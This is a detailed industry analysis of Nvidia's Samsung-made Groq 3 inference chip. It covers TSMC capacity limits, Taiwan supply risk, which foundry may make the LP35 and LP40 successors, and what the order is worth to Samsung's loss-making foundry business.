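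### A year when TSMC is sold out

Nvidia already expects to be short of supply. Kress told investors in August that revenue should grow by about 70% in the financial year ending in January 2028, although customers' forecasts pointed to it doubling. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of that financial year.

It is less clear how much of this shortage comes from TSMC. When an analyst on the call asked Huang what the key constraint was, he talked about demand and about securing land, power and buildings years ahead, but didn't name a particular supplier. Kress discussed memory at length, but mainly because of its price.

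Patel and colleagues wrote in March that TSMC's 3nm capacity was limiting the production of AI processors and was a key reason for the industry's shortage of computing power. The analysts' judgement is plausible because other chip designers were also moving to 3nm and competing with Nvidia for those production lines.

The Rubin GPU also depends on advanced packaging, but there is less direct evidence about TSMC's CoWoS lines in 2026. In November, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrate capacity. This suggests Nvidia was worried about packaging materials, though a substrate shortage is different from a CoWoS shortage. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is a sister company of Samsung Electronics, so the agreement brings no work to Samsung Electronics' foundry.

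Nvidia's orders also reflect how scarce it expects supply to be. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a US securities filing. The new total is about 30 times the annual revenue of Samsung's foundry business at its second-quarter rate. The commitments run over several years and include more than wafers, but Nvidia still could not move most of its purchasing to Samsung's foundry, even if every chip worked there.

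Splitting products between TSMC and Samsung does help in these conditions. If TSMC had to make the Groq 3 on the same 3nm lines as the GPUs, with similar yields and a chip of the same size, the 256 large dies in an LPX rack would use about 40% more wafers than the 180 in an NVL72 rack. Nvidia would therefore give up almost one and a half NVL72 racks for each LPX rack. Because Samsung makes the chip, which also needs no HBM or advanced packaging, Nvidia can sell the LPX rack without giving up those GPUs. Patel and colleagues describe this as additional revenue and capacity that no other company can get.

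The gain is limited because Nvidia can't keep adding wafers at will on Samsung's 4nm line at Pyeongtaek, which Wang reported was already full by September. The LPX rack also contains 12 terabytes of ordinary server memory, which was becoming expensive too.

Electricity may matter more. Huang told the GTC audience that a data centre, once built, is always limited by its power supply. If a data centre has no spare power, an LPX rack uses power that could have gone to GPUs. A customer short of GPUs for training models or serving millions of free users can't make up the shortage with LPX racks, although the racks can take some work off its existing GPUs.

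### An interruption in Taiwan

An earthquake, a blockade or a war could stop TSMC's factories in Taiwan, where it makes most of its advanced chips. Nvidia would then lose its main supply of six of the seven Vera Rubin chips. It would also have trouble assembling systems from its remaining chips, because it relies on Taiwan's leading server makers to build and ship those systems.

NVIDIA describes a supply chain of more than 350 factory sites in 30 countries. If a factory that makes cables or cooling parts is lost, another site can often take over. But having many sites doesn't help much when they are all short of the same GPU.

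Nvidia could keep selling from stock for a while. It held $32 billion of inventory at the end of July, and the goods it sold in the following quarter cost it about $29 billion, judging by its revenue and gross margin. The inventory would last a little over three months if all of it could be turned into finished products, but Nvidia would probably run out of some essential part sooner.

Samsung could keep making Groq 3 chips in South Korea unless a war also disrupted shipping there, but building racks with them would be harder. According to Patel and colleagues, each production tray also needs one Intel CPU, two Altera FPGAs and one BlueField-4, and Spectrum-X switches connect the racks to the GPUs. Large customers can replace the BlueField-4 with their own network card, but Nvidia would need stocks of the switches or a different design.

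Existing customers might still find the chips valuable, since a company already running NVL72 racks could add LPX racks to get more out of the ones it has. Groq also ran its own cloud service on LPUs before Nvidia was involved, so the chips can work without GPUs, particularly on smaller models. But they can't train models, and the largest models need thousands of LPUs. Nvidia would be left with a specialised product in place of a data-centre business that sells more than $100 billion a quarter.

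In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia acknowledged the geographical risk of a supply chain concentrated mainly in Asia. It expected its expansion into the United States and Latin America to add "resiliency and redundancy", but cautioned that this would depend on how quickly local manufacturers could reach the volumes it needs. Making the Groq 3 at Pyeongtaek does not change the concentration in Asia, though making it in Texas, as Korean newspapers once expected, would have reduced it slightly.

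### Arizona and Intel

TSMC's Arizona plants address the risk in Taiwan more directly than anything Samsung makes for Nvidia. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first wafer of Blackwell GPUs made there. Since TSMC uses its own process in Arizona, Nvidia can order the same chip from there and from Taiwan without the redesign that a move to Samsung would require.

TSMC's first Arizona plant makes 4nm-class chips, but the Rubin GPU needs 3nm. TSMC planned to start 3nm production at a second Arizona plant in about 2027. At the time of the announcement, the Blackwell wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Because the Arizona plants belong to TSMC, they give Nvidia no alternative if TSMC raises prices, favours other customers or has a fault in its manufacturing process.

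Intel has factories in the United States, but Nvidia has committed little to Intel's foundry. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and to develop processors with it, but did not place an order for Intel to manufacture Nvidia's own chips. Nvidia is also buying Intel's Xeon 6 processors for the DGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight Rubin GPUs, as Intel confirmed at GTC in March.

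TrendForce relayed a suggestion that Intel might package Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, which are planned for 2028. Intel would use EMIB, a method that connects neighbouring chips through small silicon bridges in the substrate. Neither Nvidia nor Intel has confirmed this. According to the same report, TSMC is expected to make the GPU itself on a 1.6nm process. Intel could therefore relieve a shortage of packaging, but Nvidia would still depend on TSMC for the chips.

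### Bargaining power and experience

Besides supplying chips, the Samsung order might help Nvidia negotiate with TSMC. A customer that already has a product running at another foundry can more credibly threaten to move its next one there, and TSMC might offer lower prices or more capacity to prevent that. Nvidia has made such a move before, when it gave Samsung the whole RTX 30 series in 2020, probably in part because of price.

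But the threat is weak while TSMC is sold out, because other customers would quickly take any capacity that Nvidia gave up. Kress said that Nvidia faced "extreme pricing conditions" for memory despite its long and deep relationships with all three major suppliers. She expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to between 71% and 72% by the quarter ending in January 2027, largely because of memory costs. Having three suppliers of similar parts didn't protect Nvidia from higher prices during a shortage, so one Samsung order for a different chip is unlikely to get it a discount from TSMC. The order could give Nvidia more bargaining power once supply catches up, which Nvidia doesn't expect before 2028.

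Nvidia's experience with Samsung could, in principle, make it less dependent on TSMC. Nvidia is learning how Samsung's 4nm process behaves in volume production, and it hired many of the Groq engineers who had worked with Samsung on it. That knowledge would save time if Nvidia wanted to make another chip at Samsung. But Patel and colleagues expect TSMC to make a later LPU, so Nvidia may not use the experience for long. It would also be only partly relevant to a second source for GPUs, which need a newer process than 4nm. Nvidia has no publicly known product on any of Samsung's newer processes.

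## Who will make the next Groq chips

Nvidia plans two successors to the Groq 3, the LP35 for 2027 and the LP40 for 2028, and has not said who will manufacture either. Samsung will probably make the LP35, which is similar to the chip it already makes. The LP40's manufacturer is less certain, and executives at both TSMC and Samsung have made remarks that could refer to it.

### The LP35 and the LP40

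Huang introduced both chips briefly in his March keynote. The LP35 will accompany Rubin Ultra, a larger GPU that Nvidia plans for later in the Rubin generation. It will be the first LPU to use NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format, and Huang promised "another few X factor speedup". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* dates both Rubin Ultra and the LP35 to 2027. Baxtel, a data-centre news site, narrows this to the second half.

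NVFP4 is useful on an LPU mainly because it saves memory. It stores each weight in 4 bits, and every group of 16 weights shares an 8-bit scaling factor, for an average of 4.5 bits per weight. Gemma 4 31B would take up about 17.4 GB in NVFP4. If the LP35 has as much SRAM as the Groq 3, that model would fit on 35 chips instead of 62, and a model with a trillion weights would need five racks instead of eight.

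The NVFP4 format alone can't explain a speedup of "a few X", since it cuts the data the chips have to read by a factor of only about 1.8. The rest might come from faster arithmetic, from having fewer chips to coordinate, or from the Rubin Ultra GPUs. Patel and colleagues describe the LP35 as a minor refresh that will stay on Samsung's 4nm process, although Huang called it "a brand new chip". They expect few changes besides NVFP4 because Nvidia wants to sell the chip soon. It will still need a new tape-out, the step in which a designer sends the finished layout to the foundry.

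The LP40 belongs to the following GPU generation, Feynman. Huang called it a "big step up" and said that Nvidia and the Groq team were building it together, but he didn't give its speed or memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia plans to bring NVLink, the connection it uses between GPUs, to its LPUs. Patel and colleagues expect this in the LP40, where NVLink would replace Groq's own links between chips. If Nvidia also used NVLink between LPUs and GPUs, it could speed up the data transfers between them, which now go over Ethernet in every layer of a large model.

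Most of the other details come from Patel and colleagues. They say TSMC will make the LP40 on N3P, an improved 3nm process, and package it with a version of CoWoS. They also describe a plan to stack DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, directly on the processor. Hybrid bonding would join the copper contacts of the two chips without solder, which allows very dense connections. The LP40 could then hold much more of a model than SRAM allows, with only slightly slower access.

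| | Groq 3 (LP30) | LP35 | LP40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned date | Second half of 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
| GPU beside it | Rubin | Rubin Ultra | Feynman |
| Main change announced by Nvidia | First LPU sold by Nvidia | NVFP4 | Joint design by Nvidia and Groq engineers |
| Foundry | Samsung 4nm, confirmed | Samsung 4nm, according to Patel and colleagues | TSMC 3nm, according to Patel and colleagues |

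### C.C. Wei's answer in April

On 16 April 2026, Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, asked TSMC how it might win back the LPU business. He said Samsung made the chip "for historical reasons", and that investors thought Samsung's foundry might finally have made real inroads into AI. TSMC's head of investor relations said the company doesn't usually discuss a specific customer's product.

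C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, said, "We are working with our customers for their next-generation LPU anyway," according to the transcript published by TSMC (2026). He added that TSMC was very confident in its technology and would try to win every piece of business it could.

Wei was almost certainly talking about Nvidia, although he did not name it and said "customers" in the plural. The question was about Nvidia's LPU, and he said "our customers" throughout the call, even when an answer could have concerned only one of them. Chen reported in *TSMC hints at next-gen LPU bid* that Wei's remark had fed speculation that Samsung's Groq order might not last.

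"Working with" a customer can mean anything from early design studies to preparing for production. Wei's answer is good evidence that TSMC was involved in a future LPU by April, but it doesn't establish that Nvidia had placed an order.

### Jun Young-hyun's answer in June

Samsung's chip head, Jun Young-hyun, met Huang at the Shilla Hotel in Seoul on 8 June. The meeting lasted about 15 minutes, according to Herald Business, and covered several kinds of memory as well as foundry work, so the two men are unlikely to have settled the details of a chip order there.

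When reporters asked Jun afterwards about expanding foundry cooperation, he mentioned the self-driving chips and the Groq chip, then said "we are also discussing cooperation for the next generation" (translation from Jeon, 2026, *Samsung's Jun Young-hyun Meets Jensen Huang, Discusses Long-Term Cooperation*). Lim (2026) quotes the same words in *Jensen Huang's final stop in Korea is Samsung*.

It isn't clear what "the next generation" refers to. Jun had just mentioned the Groq chip, so its successor is a natural reading, but he could also have meant car chips or foundry work in general. BNN Bloomberg's *Samsung Elec’s chip chief says he discussed next-generation foundry with Nvidia CEO* (2026), a Reuters report, uses the broader phrase "future generations of semiconductor products".

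Other reports were more specific than Jun. Song, in *Samsung Foundry Aims for a Rebound with NVIDIA's 'Grok Successor Chip'*, presented Jun's remark as a reference to the next Groq chip and a sign of confidence amid rumours that TSMC would get the order. Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026) named the LP40 as the chip under discussion. Jun's quoted words don't support that much detail, so the LP40 may have been the reporter's inference from Nvidia's roadmap.

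The Korean reports also differ on when the foundry cooperation would happen. 이 (2026), in *전영현 "엔비디아와 HBM4·파운드리 협력···결과로 보여줄 것*, quoted Jun as listing it with HBM4 among the short-term subjects, which would fit the LP35 better than a chip due in 2028. But Jeon quoted him as including foundry work in long-term cooperation "starting next year", so the timing doesn't identify the chip either.

### Whether both companies could be right

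Wei and Jun could both have been right if they were talking about different chips. On 24 March, before either executive spoke, Patel and colleagues wrote that Samsung would make the LP35 on its existing process in 2027 and TSMC would make the LP40 a year later.

The schedule fits Wei's part of this explanation well. Designing a new processor takes years, so TSMC could reasonably have been working on a chip for 2028 in April 2026.

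The LP35 fits what Jun said less well. To sell it in the second half of 2027, Nvidia would probably have to tape it out by early that year to leave time for test chips, production wafers and assembly, so it is very unlikely that Nvidia was still choosing a foundry in June 2026. Jun and Huang might have been discussing the LP35's quantity or price. But if Jun meant an order that Samsung had yet to win, he was more likely referring to the LP40, in which case Samsung was competing for a chip that TSMC was already working on.

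Nvidia could also have both foundries make the LP40. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Tesla has prepared its AI5 processor for both foundries. As with a GPU, though, Nvidia would have to pay for two physical designs.

None of the three companies appears to have announced a manufacturer for either chip by early December.

### The case for TSMC

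Nvidia has a documented plan to develop the LP40 alongside the Feynman GPU. It is reasonable to infer that this favours TSMC, because Nvidia's engineers already lay out NVLink circuits for TSMC's 3nm process and could reuse some of that work. But Samsung has also made a chip with NVLink, the one in Nvidia's RTX 3090.

Packaging is a better argument for TSMC if Patel and colleagues are right about the stacked memory. Samsung supplies only a single piece of silicon for the Groq 3, but the LP40 would combine a processor with DRAM. TSMC has long packaged Nvidia's largest GPUs, and Wei told investors that it was supplying the largest packages of this kind. Samsung can also stack and package chips, but it would have to persuade Nvidia to trust its methods for a major new product.

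With this design, Nvidia would lose one of the Groq 3's main advantages, which is that the chip doesn't need TSMC's wafers or packaging. TSMC was short of both in April. Wei called its packaging capacity "very tight" and expected the wafer shortage to continue into 2027. He said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output.

The conflict with GPU production might be smaller by 2028. TSMC planned three new 3nm factories. TrendForce also reported that the Feynman GPU would use a 1.6nm process, which suggests that it wouldn't compete with the LP40 for the same wafers. Other chips will still need TSMC's 3nm lines, so Nvidia would have to give up something to make LPUs there.

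The evidence on yields is weak. Wei expressed confidence in TSMC's technology but gave no figures, and neither foundry has published a yield for a comparable chip. If the reported yield of over 80% for the Groq 3 is accurate, Nvidia has little reason to abandon Samsung's 4nm process. The doubts are mostly about Samsung's newer processes, including 2nm. *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, published by Tom's Hardware, refers to "yield woes" at the company.

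### The case for Samsung

Nvidia has a strong reason to keep the LP35 at Samsung. Because Samsung has already worked on the Groq 3, Nvidia can reuse most of the layout and avoid another long move between foundries.

Samsung's earlier work on Groq's chips helps it much less with the LP40. A new process would require a new layout whether Samsung or TSMC made the chip, and Nvidia has enough engineers to do without the design help that Samsung gave Groq. According to Patel and colleagues, Groq itself had planned to leave Samsung and have TSMC make its fourth-generation LPU, with the Taiwanese company Alchip handling the physical design.

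TSMC's limited capacity is a more serious argument. On TSMC's April call, JPMorgan analyst Gokul Hariharan suggested that customers were turning to competitors mainly because TSMC was short of capacity. Wei didn't dispute this and agreed that capacity was very tight. In June, 권 reported a similar view in South Korea, that Samsung could build on its 4nm and 8nm orders to win 2nm work while TSMC was at its capacity limit.

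Samsung's 4nm line was reportedly full by September, so to make the LP40, Samsung would need to expand that line or offer Nvidia a newer process.

Samsung's 2nm process is the obvious candidate for the next LPU, and is nominally a generation ahead of the 3nm process that Patel and colleagues expect TSMC to use. It would improve the computing circuits more than the SRAM. Samsung also intends to use 2nm for the base die of future HBM5 memory, according to Tech Times. But Jun mentioned only 4nm and 8nm when he described the companies' current work, so a 2nm LPU remains speculation by observers.

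Samsung might also offer Nvidia more memory in return for foundry orders. Nvidia needs Samsung's HBM4 and the memory modules it makes for the Vera CPU. Samsung could make both the processor and the DRAM stacked on top of it. Neither company has publicly described such an arrangement.

Nvidia appears to keep the two kinds of purchase separate. Lim reported that Huang met the chairman of SK Group, SK hynix's parent, three times during his June visit, and said SK hynix would remain one of Nvidia's largest memory partners. Patel and colleagues also name SK hynix, not Samsung, as the LP40's DRAM supplier.

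Samsung normally makes the base dies for its own high-bandwidth memory, but according to an October report, it agreed to have TSMC make those for Nvidia's custom HBM4E on a 3nm process. *Samsung may use rival TSMC for Nvidia's custom HBM4E base dies* (Shaik, 2026) reports that Nvidia requested this. If the report is correct, Samsung's foundry has lost part of Samsung's own memory product to TSMC, despite the company's strength in memory.

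Samsung may have to compete with Intel as well as TSMC. Mujtaba (2026), in *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA*, reported in July that Intel was about to win both wafer and packaging work for the Feynman GPUs. If this unconfirmed report is right, Nvidia is more willing to use foundries other than TSMC for that generation, but Intel would get some of the work Samsung might hope for.

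### A freer choice than the first one

Nvidia had little practical choice but to keep the Groq 3 at Samsung, so that decision is weak evidence of which manufacturer it prefers. Its choice for the LP35 will be only slightly better evidence, because that chip extends the same design.

With the LP40, Nvidia can choose a foundry before its engineers do the physical layout. It has worked with both Samsung and TSMC, and will have seen how Samsung handled the Groq 3 in volume production. If it chose Samsung again, that would be the best evidence so far that it wants a second foundry for its AI processors. If it chose TSMC, the Samsung-made LPUs would look more like the RTX 30 series, whose successor Nvidia moved to TSMC.

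Nvidia isn't completely free to choose. Groq's earlier plans may have given TSMC a head start, but a shortage at TSMC could push Nvidia towards Samsung even if it preferred TSMC. On present evidence, TSMC is more likely to make the LP40. Wei's statement was firmer than Jun's, and it matches the detailed account Patel and colleagues had already published. Nvidia may well have decided already, since a chip for 2028 would normally need its manufacturing process settled before the end of 2026.

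## What the order means for Samsung's foundry business

At the volume DigiTimes reported in August, the Groq 3 could bring Samsung up to about $600 million a quarter. That would be a large order for the foundry, which has lost money since 2022, but it would equal less than 1% of Samsung's memory sales. The 4nm line was full before Nvidia announced the chip, so some of this revenue probably replaces what Samsung could have earned from another customer.

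### Losses and a shrinking share

Samsung doesn't publish separate results for its foundry, so figures for the losses are industry estimates, as Outlook Business noted in August. A chip factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, because the equipment loses value and the staff must be paid either way. Samsung built advanced lines but did not get enough orders to fill them.

Low yields made it harder for Samsung to win customers. TrendForce's *From Pricing War to Pricing Power* (2026) repeats a claim from the Chinese trade site ijiwei that Samsung's 3nm process once yielded only 20%. Samsung therefore competed mainly on price and reportedly offered 2nm wafers for about a third less than TSMC.

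TSMC's share of the foundry market reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung's share fell to 5.9% because its foundry revenue grew more slowly than its competitors'. *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (蘇, 2026) reports that Samsung's foundry revenue rose 1.8% from the previous quarter, while the combined revenue of the ten largest foundries rose 11.5%.

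Samsung could lose second place to SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC's revenue grew by 20% in the same quarter to more than $3 billion, or 5.4% of the market, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Samsung's lead was less than $260 million.

Samsung had also lost important customers. Nvidia moved its graphics chips to TSMC in 2022, and Qualcomm chose TSMC's 2nm process for its two flagship phone processors of 2026.

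The foundry's recovery began before Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025. Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025) reported from an October 2025 earnings call that the foundry had just won a record volume of orders, led by 2nm, and that its losses had narrowed significantly.

### Samsung's results in 2026

Expectations rose quickly during the year. In June, 권 reported that people in the industry thought the foundry could make a profit in the third quarter, helped by Nvidia's chips, Tesla's 2nm chips and orders that TSMC had no room for. Samsung was more cautious, telling investors on 30 July that a profit was possible "in the near future" but that it could not give an exact date, 권 reported. The company expected help from fuller factories, better yields and higher prices.

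Samsung's third-quarter results, published on 29 October, set company records, almost entirely because of memory. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) gives the chip division's totals, and 권's *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (2026) gives its memory sales. The rest of the division consists of the foundry and System LSI, which designs Samsung's own phone processors and other logic chips.

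| Third quarter of 2026 | Sales | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 140.7 trillion won | About 108 trillion won (implied) |
| Foundry and System LSI | 6.4 trillion won | Loss of about 1.5 trillion won (estimated) |
| Whole chip division | 147.1 trillion won | 106.5 trillion won |

The estimated loss comes from 고 (2026), in *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자*, and the implied memory profit allows for that loss. Because memory profit is so much larger, the loss estimate is sensitive to small errors. An error of less than 1.5% in an analyst's figure for memory profit would equal the entire estimated loss.

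It is also unclear how 고's estimated loss of 1.5 trillion won was split between the two businesses. If System LSI lost all of it, the foundry would have broken even. But 권 reported that brokers believed both had lost money again, and Samsung said only that the foundry's sales and profitability had improved a lot since the second quarter. Samsung would almost certainly have announced the foundry's first profit in four years if there had been one, so the June forecasts were probably too optimistic.

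Other analysts had expected the foundry to take longer to become profitable. 卜 reports in *AI需求挤压产能，三星上调芯片制造价格，最高涨幅达15%* that Lee Min-hee of BNK Investment & Securities said in August that it could turn a profit as early as 2027 if Samsung kept raising prices. Analysts had also pointed to 2027 in comments to Reuters in March.

### How much the order could be worth

At Wang's estimate of 10,000 wafers a month, Samsung would start 30,000 Groq 3 wafers a quarter. Nvidia probably pays less than $20,000 for each 4nm wafer, even after Samsung raised its 4nm prices in July 2026. Tom's Hardware reported in September 2025 that Samsung had cut the price of a 2nm wafer to $20,000, and foundries normally charge less for older processes.

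At $20,000 each, 30,000 wafers would bring in $600 million. Fortune's *Samsung reports record $80.5 billion quarterly profit as AI chip demand surges* (2026) converts 107.4 trillion won to $80.5 billion, or about 1,334 won to the dollar. At that rate, the order would be worth 0.8 trillion won a quarter, or about an eighth of the 6.4 trillion won of non-memory sales. Other assumptions give very different results:

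| Wafers a month | Price per wafer | Sales per quarter | Compared with 6.4 trillion won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | $20,000 | 0.1 trillion won | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | $10,000 (invented) | 0.4 trillion won | 6% |
| 10,000 | $20,000 | 0.8 trillion won | 12.5% |
| 15,000 | $20,000 | 1.2 trillion won | 19% |

The first row applies if the 15,000 wafers in the earlier report meant a year's production. The last row uses Wang's forecast for 2027, when Samsung's other sales will probably be higher too.

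The 6.4 trillion won includes System LSI, so the order's share of foundry sales alone would be larger. TrendForce put Samsung's foundry revenue at $3.26 billion in the second quarter, and $600 million would be 18% of that. Even at $10,000 a wafer, the order would bring in more than the difference in revenue between Samsung and SMIC. It could determine whether Samsung remains the second-largest foundry, though it would hardly change Samsung's gap with TSMC.

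These figures are a rate of production, not what Samsung earned in the third quarter, because wafers started in August were still in the factory when the quarter ended.

The favourable terms that Groq reportedly got in 2023 could also reduce the total. The July price rises applied to new orders, so Nvidia may still be paying an older price for at least some of its wafers. If Nvidia pays only for working chips rather than whole wafers, Samsung bears the cost of a low yield.

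In September, Samsung said that high-performance computing, which includes chips for AI and data centres, made up 28% of its foundry revenue. Applying that share to TrendForce's second-quarter revenue figure gives a rough estimate of $910 million for the category. If the Groq 3 were already bringing in $600 million, it would account for two-thirds of that. That is possible, but Samsung was probably still earning much less from the chip.

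The order could not make the foundry profitable by itself. Even if these wafers cost Samsung nothing to make, 0.8 trillion won would cover only about half of the estimated quarterly loss of the two non-memory businesses.

### What else the advanced lines make

Samsung itself appears to be the largest user of its 4nm line. According to the Korean news site iNews24, DigiTimes reported that base dies, the bottom chips in Samsung's HBM4 stacks, take up more than half of the company's 4nm capacity.

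Demand for HBM4 base dies is growing quickly. Samsung's HBM4 sales more than tripled between the second and third quarters, 권 reported. Samsung also said the base die had reached the best yield of any Samsung foundry product so early in mass production. That is a good sign for the 4nm process, but weaker evidence that the much larger Groq 3 will yield well.

The 4nm line also makes processors for Qualcomm and other outside customers. *Samsung pitches 5nm as HBM4, Nvidia orders push 4nm lines to full* (Wang, 2026) cited industry officials who expected base dies and Nvidia's chips to keep 4nm fully booked through 2027, so Samsung's sales staff were offering customers its 5nm process.

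김 and 이 (2026), in *삼성전자 “파운드리 2나노 수주 과제 전년 대비 2배 이상 증가*, reported that Samsung planned to begin full mass production of a 4nm neural processing unit, or AI chip, for a large customer in the fourth quarter. Samsung didn't name the customer. The chip could be the Groq 3, in which case Samsung's schedule was a few months behind Nvidia's announcement of full production in August. It could also be another company's chip, which would leave less production capacity for Nvidia's.

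In early August, Chosun Biz estimated that Samsung's foundry was using 70–80% of its total capacity, according to TrendForce. Its advanced lines were already at their maximum, so most of the idle equipment must have been for older processes. In October, Samsung expected utilisation of its 8nm and newer lines to exceed 100%. A factory can run slightly above its rated capacity, for example by postponing maintenance, but such a forecast mainly shows that customers want more than Samsung can make.

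The newest orders are for 2nm. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025, including some from large cloud companies. That forecast counts designs rather than wafers or revenue, and a design can take years to reach mass production. Samsung's 2nm yield was also still a problem. TrendForce cited an estimate of 60%, while the industry considered 70% necessary for large orders from companies such as Qualcomm and AMD.

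Samsung forecasts that high-performance computing will provide more than half of its foundry revenue in 2027. A month before making that forecast, it set a target of 66% for 2029 at an investor event (황, 2026, *삼성전자 "2029년 파운드리 고객사 4배·HPC 매출 비중 66%로 확대"*).

The Groq 3 could provide a good part of that growth, but probably not most of it. If Samsung's other foundry sales stayed the same, high-performance computing would have to bring in about $1.4 billion more per quarter to make up half of foundry sales. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 Groq 3 wafers a month would add at most $300 million of that. The chip would contribute more if the 28% included little of its revenue, but Samsung would still need several other big products.

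### Whether the Groq 3 adds to sales

In 2023 almost any order would have helped Samsung fill its advanced lines, but by 2026 it no longer needed that help with 4nm. According to 卜, the Pyeongtaek line had been full since late 2025, several months before Huang thanked Samsung on stage. Early Groq 3 wafers may have used some of that capacity, but Samsung would have had plenty of work for the line without Nvidia's larger order.

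Samsung was also turning customers away. Outlook Business reported that Chinese companies were particularly keen to get capacity, but that Samsung also had to supply American customers and make its own chips. Samsung therefore gains from another Groq 3 wafer only the difference between what Nvidia pays and what the next customer would have paid. If Nvidia still pays the 2023 price, that difference could be negative.

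The reported volumes also leave little spare capacity. If base dies use more than half of the line and the Groq 3 uses 10,000 wafers a month, Samsung must be able to make more than 20,000 wafers a month before supplying Qualcomm or anyone else. In September, Farooqui (2026) reported in *Samsung considers expanding 4nm capacity as HBM4 demand rises* that Samsung was considering an expansion. If Samsung goes ahead, more of the Groq 3 revenue will be real growth, but Samsung will have to pay for the equipment first.

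The order still helps indirectly, because a full line lets Samsung raise its prices. In July it charged American and Chinese customers 10–15% more for new 4nm orders, and customers in Taiwan 5–10% more. TrendForce, citing ijiwei, listed higher-than-expected Groq 3 production among the reasons for the capacity shortage. Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, considered the size of the increase less important than customers' continued orders.

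Higher prices can improve profits faster than extra volume because Samsung doesn't have to make more chips. If prices rose 10% on half of its foundry revenue (a hypothetical share), Samsung would gain about $160 million a quarter at almost no extra cost. The effect will be gradual, Kim said, because older contracts keep their lower prices until new ones replace them.

Samsung could probably have raised prices without the Groq 3, given how much of the line it needs for HBM4. But an outside order is better evidence of the foundry's competitiveness than an internal one, because Samsung's memory business has a strong reason to use the company's own foundry, whereas Nvidia could have dropped the Groq design.

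### Tesla, OpenAI and Anthropic

Supporters of the deal also argue that Nvidia's order will attract other AI companies. Kim Yong-seok, a professor at Gachon University, told 권 in June that Groq was a meaningful customer because Nvidia had effectively absorbed it. He thought large technology companies were likely to give Samsung more orders, but only if it improved its 2nm yield further. The customers who have since appeared, or were already there, are:

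| Company | Date | Status | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | By September 2025 | Contract signed | 2nm |
| Apple | 2025 | Contract signed | Not stated |
| Qualcomm | Talks public since January 2026 | No agreement by late September, reportedly because of price | 2nm |
| Anthropic | By early July 2026 | Reported talks | Not stated |
| Broadcom | July 2026 | Agreement on AI chips announced by Samsung | Not stated |
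| Google | August 2026 | Reported talks | 4nm |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Joint work confirmed by OpenAI | Not stated |

Tesla came first and is the clearest case, because Nvidia's order can't have influenced it. Tesla's $16.5 billion contract for the AI6, a processor for its cars and robots, was already public when Tom's Hardware wrote about Samsung's 2nm prices in September 2025. The following month, TrendForce's *Samsung 3Q Profit Hits 3-Year High on Memory, Foundry* (2025) reported that Samsung would also make Tesla's AI5 on 2nm. Both reports predate Nvidia's deal with Groq.

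Tesla's contract is also much larger. Even at the upper estimate of $2.4 billion a year, the Groq 3 would take almost seven years to bring in as much, and Nvidia plans to replace it much sooner.

Six months after Nvidia's announcement, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, told a press conference in Seoul that OpenAI and Samsung had made progress on "joint production and research on the next-generation chips we are developing". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung* notes that OpenAI didn't say which chip this meant. It could be a new design or a second version of Jalapeño, OpenAI's first inference processor, which TSMC makes.

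Kim's statement does not connect the work to Nvidia. Broadcom is at least as likely a link, because it helped OpenAI design Jalapeño and reached its own agreement with Samsung in July. OpenAI has given no date, quantity or contract value, so the phrase "joint production" may make the plan sound firmer than it is.

An order from Anthropic is the least certain. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that the company is negotiating, and many such talks end without an order. Samsung's talks with Qualcomm have been public since January, and observers in April thought an agreement was close, but the companies were still arguing about price in late September.

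OpenAI and Anthropic both emerged as prospective customers after March 2026, but the timing is weak evidence that Nvidia's order attracted them. TSMC was short of capacity throughout the period, which would have sent customers to Samsung anyway. Lee Min-hee gave this explanation in August and noted that Intel was benefiting too. Lee Jong-hwan of Sangmyung University similarly said that customers now consider who can make a chip when they need it, as well as which factory is best.

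The Groq 3 is also a poor guide to Samsung's newer processes. It is made on 4nm, so its yields don't show a customer considering 2nm how Samsung compares with TSMC on that process. The order is more relevant to Google's reported talks, which concern the same 4nm process. If Samsung can make a chip as large as the Groq 3 with good yields, Google has more reason to trust it with a large AI processor on 4nm. There is no public sign that Google has given this as a reason for the talks.

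Kim Rok-ho suggested a better test, which is whether customers return with their next chip, because a first order can have many causes. This is especially relevant to the Groq 3, since Nvidia took over a design already prepared for Samsung. A decision to make the LP40 at Samsung would probably do more to persuade other companies than the current order has.

### The plant in Taylor

Tesla's chips are the first product at Samsung's new plant in Taylor, Texas, where Korean newspapers once expected Groq's chip to come first. 권 reported in June that Samsung planned to start making Tesla's AI5 and AI6 there in the second half of 2026, and local media reported in September that trial production had begun.

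On its October earnings call, Samsung described an earlier stage, saying it had started operating the cleanroom (the dust-free hall that houses the machines) and moving in equipment. Both accounts could be true if Samsung ran test wafers on the first machines while installing others. Customers also can learn little from trial production about when they will be able to buy chips in volume.

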